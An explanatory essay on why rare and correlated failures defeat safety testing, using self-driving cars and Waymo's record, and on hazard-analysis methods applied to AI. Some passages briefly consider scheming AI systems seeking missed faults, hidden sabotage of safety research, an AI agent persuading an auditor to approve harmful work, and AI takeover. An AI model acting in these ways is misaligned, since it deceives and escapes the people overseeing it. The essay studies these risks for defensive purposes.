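A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers slightly after each batch of examples. If one mile in a million contains something dangerous, a batch of 10,000 miles has about a 1% chance of containing any danger. The network therefore learns nothing about danger from most batches, but an occasional batch changes it a great deal. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng proved that if dangerous events make up a share 10⁻ʳ of the data, the variance of the adjustments (a measure of their random variation) is at least 10ʳ times as large as it would be if training left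 out the uninformative examples. For one dangerous mile in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large.

As a self-driving car gets safer, it meets fewer dangerous events to learn from. According to Liu and Feng, methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, but in driving the ratio of ordinary to dangerous events often exceeds a million to one.

The number of possible combinations adds to the difficulty. In an earlier version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng pointed out that a drive through a city can involve many road users, several kinds of junction, and changes in weather and light. Familiar things can combine in ways that call for opposite responses. Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the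 ground, the person may be a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car could get this wrong even if it had encountered thousands of people, poles and stop signs before.

Liu and Feng suggest three remedies. Developers can collect or generate more dangerous events, including near misses. They can build systems that generalise better, as people do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Or they can keep cars out of danger, for example by making them drive more defensively or by adding roadside sensors that see round corners.

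Engineers can simulate a rare event as often as they like, but they have to know which events to simulate. Koopman, Kane and Black warn against relying on records of human crashes, which leave out situations that people handle well. Their example is an automatic braking system that works badly on tight bends. If drivers always slow down before such bends, the records may never reveal the problem, but it will appear when a self-driving car takes the bends faster. A list of scenarios based on past accidents can have the same gap when a new kind of system takes over the work.

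### Surprises that reach a whole fleet at once

The calculations so far assume that surprises arrive independently. Koopman, Kane and Black give several reasons to doubt this. Every car in a fleet has the same software and so the same faults. A blizzard, a clock change or a night of strange Halloween costumes affects all the cars in a region at once. An attacker who finds a security flaw can use it against the whole fleet.

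Such correlated surprises undermine the plan to repair faults as they appear. A fault might cause 100 crashes in a year if left unrepaired. If they occur at random times, the first comes after a few days on average, and engineers who repair the fault promptly prevent most of the other 99. If all 100 occur on the same evening, the engineers prevent none, even though the average rate over the year is the same. Koopman, Kane and Black compare correlated accidents to a "zero day attack", in which someone exploits a software flaw before its makers have had time to fix it.

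Correlation also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Ten thousand cars driven through one mild winter provide a lot of evidence about ordinary traffic but only one winter's evidence about the weather, because they all share the same winter. If a severe blizzard comes once every 20 years, testing more cars doesn't shorten the wait for one.

### People who help from a distance

By 2026, Koopman had concluded that developers cannot catch every edge case, which he now defined as anything missing or under-represented in a car's training data. The world keeps changing, and the number of such cases is practically infinite. He thinks developers only need to catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk, but that even this is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all.

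In the meantime, robotaxi companies rely on remote human assistants. When a car's software is uncertain, for instance about the colour of a traffic light, it can request advice from an assistant, who looks at the scene. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not yet viable without this help outside very restricted conditions, and he rejects company executives' description of it as merely optional advice.

Human helpers are a safeguard against unlisted situations, because nobody has to predict what the car will need help with. But Koopman says four things have to go right. The car must request help when it needs it, but machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The helper must understand what is happening, have enough time and control to deal with it, and avoid mistakes that the car can't correct. If each of these four things went right 95% of the time, independently of the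 others, all four would go right only about 81% of the time.

Surprises that affect many cars at once can also overwhelm the people who assist them. Koopman worries that a power cut could make a large number of cars ask for help at the same time. Suppose 20 assistants look after a fleet and each request takes one assistant five minutes. They can easily handle one request a minute, but if a power cut stops 400 cars at once, the last car will wait more than an hour and a half.

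### From roads to AI systems

Much of this arithmetic applies to any AI system that developers release, monitor and repair. Chang and colleagues apply their argument to language models as well as cars. A developer who blocks each new trick for getting round a model's safeguards may be in the position of either of Koopman's teams, and can't tell which from the number of tricks blocked. Copies of a model share its faults, as cars in a fleet do, so a published trick may work on all of them within hours.

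A clean record also provides less assurance as use grows. If a model completes a million tasks without serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three harmful outcomes per million tasks. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a year, the record is consistent with up to 300 harmful outcomes a year.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety if some harm stays hidden, as sabotaged safety research might. If people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, then *n* trials with no noticed failures give an upper limit of 3/(*dn*) on the failure rate, instead of 3/*n*. If they notice one failure in a hundred, they need a hundred times as many trials to reach the same limit.

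Finding and repairing faults one at a time also means letting each kind of fault appear at least once. On the road, a safety driver may intervene in time, and engineers can investigate even a fatal crash. Nobody could do the same after an AI takeover, so developers would have to learn from near misses and milder failures.

The biggest difference is that a hacker or a scheming AI system looks for the one fault the engineers missed. The formula for the two cars treats *r* as fixed, which is reasonable for blizzards but not for deliberate attacks. Driving statistics are therefore a better guide to accidents with AI than to attacks by people or AI systems.

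Testers can search for weaknesses too. Liu and Feng have trained simulated traffic to manoeuvre against the car under test, which makes dangerous encounters far more common than on a real road. This can quickly reveal dangers that would take years to appear in ordinary driving, but only those the simulator can reproduce.

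## How defenders of scenario-based vehicle testing reply

Most engineers who test self-driving cars accept that they can't prove a car safe by driving it until every rare danger has turned up, but they don't think testing against described scenarios must fail for the same reason. In their view, a strange encounter on the road is usually an unusual combination of ordinary quantities, such as speed, distance and grip, which engineers can describe without having seen the encounter.

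### A few descriptions for endless encounters

This idea underlies the international standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022). It groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from other traffic, the car's perception of the scene, or control of the vehicle, for instance on ice. The German research project PEGASUS, which finished in 2019, took a similar approach to motorway driving.

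Consider a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. Engineers begin with a description in words and turn it into a "logical scenario", which gives a range for each quantity that matters. For a cut-in, the ranges might be:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of the self-driving car | 60–130 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40–130 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the line | 2–60 m |
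| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.3–2 m/s |

Engineers can choose one value from each row to get a concrete test to run in a simulator. Hungar (2021), in *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, derives all potentially relevant test cases this way from a finite number of logical scenarios.

Engineers can also work out which cut-ins a car ought to survive. If the self-driving car is closing on the other at speed *v*, starts to brake after *t* seconds and slows at a rate *b*, it needs a gap of at least

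*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.75 seconds needs a gap of about 7 metres to avoid a collision when closing at 20 km/h, and about 19 metres at 40 km/h. One formula can therefore divide infinitely many cut-ins into those a driver with these reactions could avoid and those they could not. UN rules on automated lane keeping make a similar distinction by forbidding the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

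Checking that a car meets this standard still takes many tests. With 20 values for each quantity, four quantities give 160,000 combinations and ten give about 10 trillion. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* concludes that exhaustive testing is not feasible. Engineers can concentrate on the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions, and assume that a car which copes with gaps of 20 and 22 metres will cope with 21. That assumption is reasonable for brakes but less safe for software that recognises objects, which may fail to detect a car at a certain angle in a certain light.

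A scheme like this can cover causes that nobody imagined. A loose tyre, a runaway pram and a deer all enter the lane from the side at some speed, so tests with a generic obstacle help prepare a car for each. But this doesn't work when the right response depends on what the object is. For example, Koopman's person with a hand on a stop sign has the same position and speed whether he is a pedestrian or a construction worker.

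The scheme leaves out other dangers. ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways, and it excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the ways people interact with the car's controls. Such a scenario also describes only one car and its surroundings, with no parameter for how many other cars in the fleet are in the same difficulty at the same moment.

### Making the unknown part smaller

Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with unknown hazards directly. It concerns harm from a system that has not broken down but whose design is inadequate, such as a working camera whose software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. The standard divides situations into four groups:

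| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Engineers have described it, and the car copes | Nobody has described it, but the car would cope |
| Unsafe | Engineers have described it, and the car fails | Nobody has described it, and the car would fail |

Engineers start with the known unsafe situations. They improve the design, or restrict where and when the car may drive, until the car can handle these situations or no longer meets them. They also search for unknown unsafe situations by analysing the design, driving on real roads and running randomised simulations, and then address the ones they find in the same way. ISO 34502 also has an annex on random testing, within set constraints, to find unknown critical scenarios.

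This answers the complaint that people who use scenarios ignore what they haven't thought of. But the engineers can't tell how many unknown unsafe scenarios there are. They can count the ones they have removed, but Koopman's example of the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise shows how little that count may reveal about the rest. To justify releasing a car, they also need evidence about what is left.

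### Have engineers seen every kind of situation?

Some researchers have tried to measure how complete a set of scenarios is. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) examines whether the scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the conditions in which a car is meant to drive. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) addresses when engineers can stop collecting scenarios.

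They treat driving data like a child's collection of picture cards, with each type of scenario as a different card. In one of their examples, engineers have 50,000 recorded samples of motorway driving and have sorted them into 45 types, such as lane changes and cut-ins. The engineers suppose that they have missed one more type, which makes up a share *p* of all samples. If that type is much rarer than the others, the rule of three gives the number of samples *S* that they need to be confident of seeing it. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6:

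*S* ≈ 4.6/*p*

For a type that makes up one sample in 10,000, the formula gives about 46,000 samples. Hauer and colleagues simulated the whole collection, including the known types, and got 46,561. The engineers already have more than that, so they can be 99% confident that they haven't missed a type this common. If they care about types ten times rarer, they need 512,982 samples and must collect more. The number of types they already know makes almost no difference to how many samples they need.

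The method gives engineers a definite rule for stopping, but the guarantee is modest. If each sample covered a mile of driving, the method would rule out a missing type that came up once every 10,000 miles. Many motorists drive that far in a year, whereas Americans drive more than 90 million miles for each road death. The calculation also covers only one missing type at a time. A thousand missing types, each making up one sample in a million, would together account for a thousandth of all driving, and the test would rule out none of them. To judge their combined share, engineers need something like the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical measure of how often unseen types will occur.

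The result also depends on how finely people sort the data. Only one of the four distributions that Hauer and colleagues tried came entirely from real American driving data, which other researchers had sorted by hand into six types. Everything had to go into one of the six, so no new type could appear. Finer categories avoid this problem, but more of them will be rare, and engineers need more data to find them all. Hauer and colleagues also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the situations that occur in mountains.

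Even a complete list of scenario types would not show that the car handles every version of each type, which Hauer and colleagues leave as a separate question. The aim in European law is also narrower than covering every situation. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry's DGITM, describes the aim as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations.

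### Looking for crashes on purpose

Engineers can make dangerous situations more common in simulation than on the road, then correct the crash estimate for the difference. Suppose a simulator produces aggressive cut-ins 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, and a car crashes in 50 of them over a million simulated miles. Each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, so the estimate for real traffic is 0.05 such crashes per million miles, or one every 20 million miles. Engineers would need about a billion miles of ordinary traffic to see 50 of them.

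If some cause of crashes never occurs in the simulator, no weighting can put it back, and the estimate will be too low.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only six of the 14 driving skills tested, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also found a number of unsafe scenarios that nobody had known about, which is what defenders of testing say a good search should do. However, a system that crashes this often has many faults to find, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the same search would work on a car that crashes once in several million miles.

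Engineers can also use near misses to estimate the crash rate without observing any crashes. They do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the ends of distributions. They might record the time to collision in each encounter, which is the number of seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changed course. Suppose this time falls below 1.5 seconds in one encounter in 1,000, below 1 second in one in 10,000, and below half a second in one in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the time reaches zero, meaning the vehicles crash, in one encounter in a million.

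The extrapolation is sensitive to the shape of the curve. A standard formula for the chance that a near miss is at least *y* seconds worse than the threshold is

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the heaviness of the tail. The steady tenfold pattern corresponds to *ξ* close to zero. If *ξ* were 0.1 and *σ* stayed the same, the estimate would be one crash in about 190,000 encounters. If *ξ* were −0.1, it would be one in about 125 million. With only 100 near misses on record, engineers could hardly tell these curves apart.

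The method also assumes that crashes are worse versions of near misses. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes late, but a car that never detects a certain kind of trailer may have no near misses before it hits one.

Defenders can't assume that an elaborate test works. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared existing ways of testing self-driving cars and found that many were not both effective at revealing faults and valid as evidence about safety.

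### Combining the evidence

Because each method has gaps, regulators now ask for several at once. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system (organised procedures for handling risk) and make a safety case that their cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also calls for testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and for monitoring and reports after release.

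This approach relies less on a fixed list of tests than older vehicle rules do. That makes sense if the list will always be incomplete, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework, but said they should not be taken as definitive validation of the technology.

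Monitoring lets companies release cars gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the usual practice of starting with a small fleet and enlarging it as long as no surprises occur. It cites an argument that this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, because any claim of extreme reliability has a real chance of being wrong. If a company has driven *n* miles without a serious failure, the rule of three implies that it should expect at most 0.3 serious failures in the next *n*/10 miles, however large *n* is. Gradual release doesn't limit how severe a failure could be.

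Designers also need a fallback for situations that a car can't handle. A robotaxi can ask a remote assistant for advice, slow down, or stop, but stopping is safe only in some places.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest published record with which to judge these methods. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

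| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rates are exact, so they don't include any error in the comparison.

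Researchers outside Waymo have found a similar advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall than for human drivers. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher.

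These results are good evidence against the most pessimistic views of how self-driving cars handle rare situations. If unfamiliar encounters regularly led to injuries, Waymo's cars could not have driven so far with so few injuries. But the figures cover only particular cities without much snow, and they leave out freeways. They also combine many versions of the software, so a new version could be worse than the average.

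The remaining crashes differ in mix from those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share of the remaining crashes shrinks. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, regardless of fault, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers. A list of scenarios weighted by how people crash would therefore underweight rear-end collisions.

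The record does not settle the question of fatal crashes. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo's total, and Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* puts the requirement at about 300 million.

Waymo has tried to fill this gap with scenarios. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one driver. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that Waymo's cars would prevent many deaths that human drivers cause, but little evidence of whether the software might make fatal mistakes that people don't.

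Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough before releasing it, using a safety case that breaks down the possible hazards and sets criteria for each. It uses its crash record only as a later check. Average results can support confidence in this process, but they don't show that its list of hazards is complete.

### The power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that many Waymo cars blocked streets, some of them in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

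Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars handled 7,000 of them successfully on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm their choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a sudden rush of these requests, and that delays in answering them added to the congestion.

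The situation each car faced was on the list. The trouble came from the number of cars facing it at once, which a scenario about one car at one intersection doesn't include. An engineer could have simulated a dark traffic light many times without discovering that the assistants, who were the fallback for unexpected situations, would fall behind and create a new one.

Within days, the company announced an update that would give cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it also planned to strengthen its emergency procedures.

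### The school buses

School buses caused a longer-lasting problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus but set off again while the lights were still flashing.

This failure also came from a combination, in this case of two design goals. Waymo had designed its cars to yield to school buses, and also to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the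 fault.

The problem was hard to fix. On 5 November, Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, that software updates had resolved it. By 20 November the district had counted five more violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24.

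Remote help did not always prevent the problem either. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by American accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. It did not hit anyone. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

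Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further violation on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, the regulator began examining whether Waymo's repair was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after the company said the repair was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Schools were on holiday for part of that time.

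Human drivers break this law too. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. We can't tell from these totals whether Waymo's cars are worse than other cars without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. But the totals do show why Waymo's 24 violations could persist alongside an excellent crash record.

### When a fleet can afford surprises

Waymo's crash comparison counts stalled cars and illegal passes only when they lead to a crash. The company can therefore have far fewer injuries than human drivers and still keep discovering failures that its tests missed. Defenders are right that the cars were much safer than human drivers on average, even though the list was incomplete, as critics say.

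Both can be right because most of the failures were mild and Waymo could still change the cars afterwards. Sometimes the best correction is to stop an activity. According to an NHTSA recall covering 3,871 systems, Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair. The restriction limited the danger before anyone knew how to fix the software. By contrast, CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses.

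A severe failure across the fleet could cancel Waymo's safety gains. Its cars have had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If a faulty update caused serious crashes in 1.5% of 3,871 cars before anyone could stop them, the resulting 58 crashes would outnumber those avoided. Years of good results from separate journeys give little information about the chance of such a failure. AI developers face the same limit, since they can correct a model's mild failures but could not correct a takeover.

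## How complete lists of hazards can be made, and how complete they have been

To prevent an AI takeover, developers would have to find the routes to it beforehand. Engineers in older industries search for hazards using procedures in which an analyst questions every part of a system in turn instead of writing down whatever comes to mind. These procedures find hazards that people might otherwise overlook. But each starts from something the analyst has to supply, such as a bad outcome or a diagram, and the search is largely limited to what that starting point covers.

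### Working backwards from an outcome

An analyst drawing a fault tree starts with an outcome that people want to avoid and works backwards to its possible direct causes, then to the possible causes of each of those. The analyst joins causes with AND if the outcome needs all of them, and with OR if any one is enough.

Suppose the outcome is that an AI assistant emails a confidential file to someone outside the company. The assistant has to attach the wrong file AND the company's filter has to let the email through. The filter lets it through if it fails to recognise the file OR if someone has switched it off. If the assistant attaches a confidential file to one email in 1,000, the filter fails to recognise 2% of such files, and the filter is off 1% of the time, the chance of a leak per email is about

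0.001 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000. Engineers can also read off the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome, known as minimal cut sets. There are two here, and the wrong attachment appears in both. Touzet and colleagues suggest using cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify and block first.

The multiplication assumes that the assistant and the filter make mistakes independently. But a misleading file name that fools the assistant may also fool the filter. If the filter misses half the files that the assistant misjudges, leaks become about 17 times as frequent, although every box in the tree stays the same. An analyst can therefore list every cause and still be badly wrong about the risk.

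A fault tree also covers only the outcome at the top. A tree about email would not include an assistant that read the file aloud to a customer on the phone, though the damage would be the same. Analysts often pair fault trees with event trees, which run forwards from a single event, such as the release of a model with weak safeguards, and branch wherever a defence might hold or fail.

### Asking how each command could be unsafe

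System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, comes from a different view of accidents. Nancy Leveson, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed it, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can establish it by checking the parts one at a time. An analyst using STPA works through four stages:

1. Name the losses that people refuse to accept, and the conditions that could lead to them.
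2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people, teams and software, and the feedback that each controller gets.
3. Ask of every command in the diagram how it could be unsafe.
4. Ask why that might happen.

Stage 3 uses the same four questions each time. For example, a security team might be able to shut down an AI agent. Things could go wrong if the team:

- doesn't shut the agent down while it is leaking secrets;
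- shuts it down when nothing is wrong;
- shuts it down too late;
- keeps it shut down for too long.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, first published in June 2025, Simon Mylius applied the method to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. Some of the causes Mylius found were technical, such as a fault in the command that erases the agent's memory between tasks, with no check that the memory has been erased. Others involved people and organisations. The team might delay a shutdown because the company wanted an urgent project finished and the security staff had no authority to overrule its managers. A human auditor might approve harmful work because the agent had persuaded the auditor to do so.

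An analyst who asks only which part might break has no reason to think of the delayed shutdown, because every piece of equipment in it works as its designers intended.

We know less about how much an ordinary workshop would have missed. Mylius started with an existing sketch of a safety case for the same agent and found several causes that it should address, but nobody had meant the sketch to be exhaustive. No other team held a workshop on the same problem, and Mylius claims only that unstructured methods may miss such causes. The paper recommends a similar comparison, in which a developer would have one or two people analyse a single threat with STPA, then check their findings against those of its current methods.

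The best practical evidence in the paper comes from Google. Two engineers there spent five months part-time using STPA to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and catching these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google could compare these findings with past incidents, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

STPA gives analysts a way to tell when they have finished. A diagram with 24 commands produces 96 questions, and anyone can check whether the analysts have answered them all. But the questions cover only what is in the diagram. Mylius left the internet outside the system's boundary and did not examine anything that happened before deployment. All six losses were losses to the company, such as stolen secrets, lower productivity and a damaged reputation, although the paper notes that a full analysis might add others, such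 as harm to national security. The 18 hazards came from a threat model that Mylius assumed somebody had already written. These were reasonable choices for a demonstration, but in a real analysis, a danger overlooked in the threat model might never come up in the questions.

### Searching for danger and arguing for safety

Developers often want a list of hazards to use in a safety case. Touzet and colleagues think that modelling risk and writing a safety case have conflicting aims. A risk modeller tries to trace every path from a source of danger to the harm it could do, while the writer of a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that would credibly support the claim that a system is safe.

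A safety case may replace an untestable claim with a testable one. For example, "this model could not help a criminal shut down a hospital" might become "this model failed 40 hacking exercises". The exercises may be good evidence, but the safety case no longer describes how a criminal would use the model to shut down the hospital, so readers can't see which steps the exercises left out.

Leveson criticised safety cases more severely in 2011. In Touzet and colleagues' account, she warned that a compelling argument for safety can hide plausible failures that nobody has examined. Authors who set out to prove that a system is safe also tend to look for evidence that it is and disregard the rest without realising it. She thought they should instead try to show that the system was unsafe.

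A British accident illustrates her point. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork rather than a chance to find the danger.

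However, someone writing a safety case can state the gap openly. Suppose they divide the claim "this system is safe" into "hazard A is under control", "hazard B is under control", and so on. The argument works only if these are all the hazards that matter. A careful writer states this as a separate completeness claim, gives reasons to believe it, and records the possible reasons to doubt it (called defeaters), such as "nobody considered what two of these agents could do together". Anthropic's Claim 7, that its threat modelling was sufficient, is a completeness claim. Because Anthropic stated it separately, Mowshowitz could reject it without disputing the other seven.

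A safety case may need several such claims. Mylius's template for a safety case based on STPA requires five lists: the losses, the hazards behind each loss, the commands that prevent each hazard, the ways each command could be unsafe, and the causes of each unsafe command. The argument has a gap if any list is incomplete. If the five judgements are independent, someone must be about 99.8% confident that each list is complete to be 99% confident that they all are.

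Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that risk models have the same difficulty, because a total built from many uncertain estimates is uncertain too. So their argument is a reason to search for hazards before writing the safety case, and perhaps to have different people do the search, but it doesn't show that the search will find every hazard.

### What developers promise to look for

Carmakers that follow ISO 21448 are expected to search for hazards they don't yet know about. By the end of 2025, AI developers had promised very little searching of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation where most of Touzet's co-authors also work, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was a commitment to look for previously unknown risks. Nine companies scored 0% because their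 frameworks did not mention the subject, and none of the others scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks".

An early version of OpenAI's framework described its categories of risk as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed the company to a "dedicated workstream" for adding new ones. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored contained no such commitment.

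Meta did best on a related criterion about how a company adds newly discovered risks to its analysis. It scored 75% because it allowed for entirely new kinds of risk and promised to design tests for them. But its process begins only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so Meta might overlook a harmful ability that fell slightly short of that.

Cohere left nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, off its list for an unusual reason. It considered research on their likelihood methodologically immature. Immature research is a reason to be uncertain about a danger rather than to exclude it. A company that excludes dangers on this basis will tend to leave out the newest ones, which people have studied least.

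The scores measure written promises, and companies may search more widely than they promise. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues counted only what was in the frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. They also used a demanding standard, taken from industries with decades of practice, and even the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, got only 34% overall. Still, a developer that wants people to believe its list is nearly complete has to explain how it searched, and the frameworks mostly left that out.

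### Lists that are complete by definition

Some lists are complete without any search at all. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort every way in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans into five categories. Either nobody intended to kill, or the intention came from:

- a state;
- another institution, such as a company;
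- an individual or small group;
- an AI system.

The list has to be complete because any such event is either intended or unintended, and Critch and Tsimerman recognise only these four possible sources of intention. Humanity must therefore prevent all five kinds of event to avoid being killed in this way, a conclusion they call a tautology.

They illustrate the categories with stories. In the story about unintended deaths, robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. In the story about states, countries programme fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when someone crosses a line, and each counterattack crosses another line. A treaty against automatic retaliation might prevent that war, but it would not stop a state from using AI to design a deadly virus, which belongs in the same category.

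Critch and Tsimerman want to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and their list suits that purpose. But an engineer couldn't use it to work out what to build, because it offers no safeguards, as they acknowledge. They regard the choice of safeguards as a political question about who should hold the power to prevent such an outcome.

A complete list can be more useful than this if it divides up the problem differently. Suppose that stock keeps disappearing from a warehouse. A list of "employees and outsiders" covers every possible thief, but it doesn't tell the owner where to put a lock. If the warehouse has four doors and no other openings, a list of the doors is also complete, and four good locks will stop any thief, whatever the motive. Developers who make inability arguments are looking for such "doors" for AI, but they can't show by definition that they have found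 them all.

### The car that would not start

People have to fill in all these trees, diagrams and lists, and an experiment suggests they are bad at noticing what is missing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarised the results.

Three groups of students each saw a different version of the tree. The first group saw the full tree, which had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief. The second group's tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the third group's left out the battery, fuel and other engine problems. Every tree also had a branch called "all other problems", and the students were warned that the named branches probably didn't cover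 every possibility. They then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and divided them among the branches.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of the 100 delays to "all other problems" and 39 to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8 to "all other problems", six times as many as the first group. They attributed only twice as many.

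| Share of delays | Full tree | Shorter tree, if students had allowed for the missing branches | Shorter tree, actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53.2% | 53.2% | roughly 85% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 46.8% | roughly 15% |

The students attributed most of the missing delays to the three causes listed. People shown such a list might conclude that safeguards against those causes would solve nearly the whole problem.

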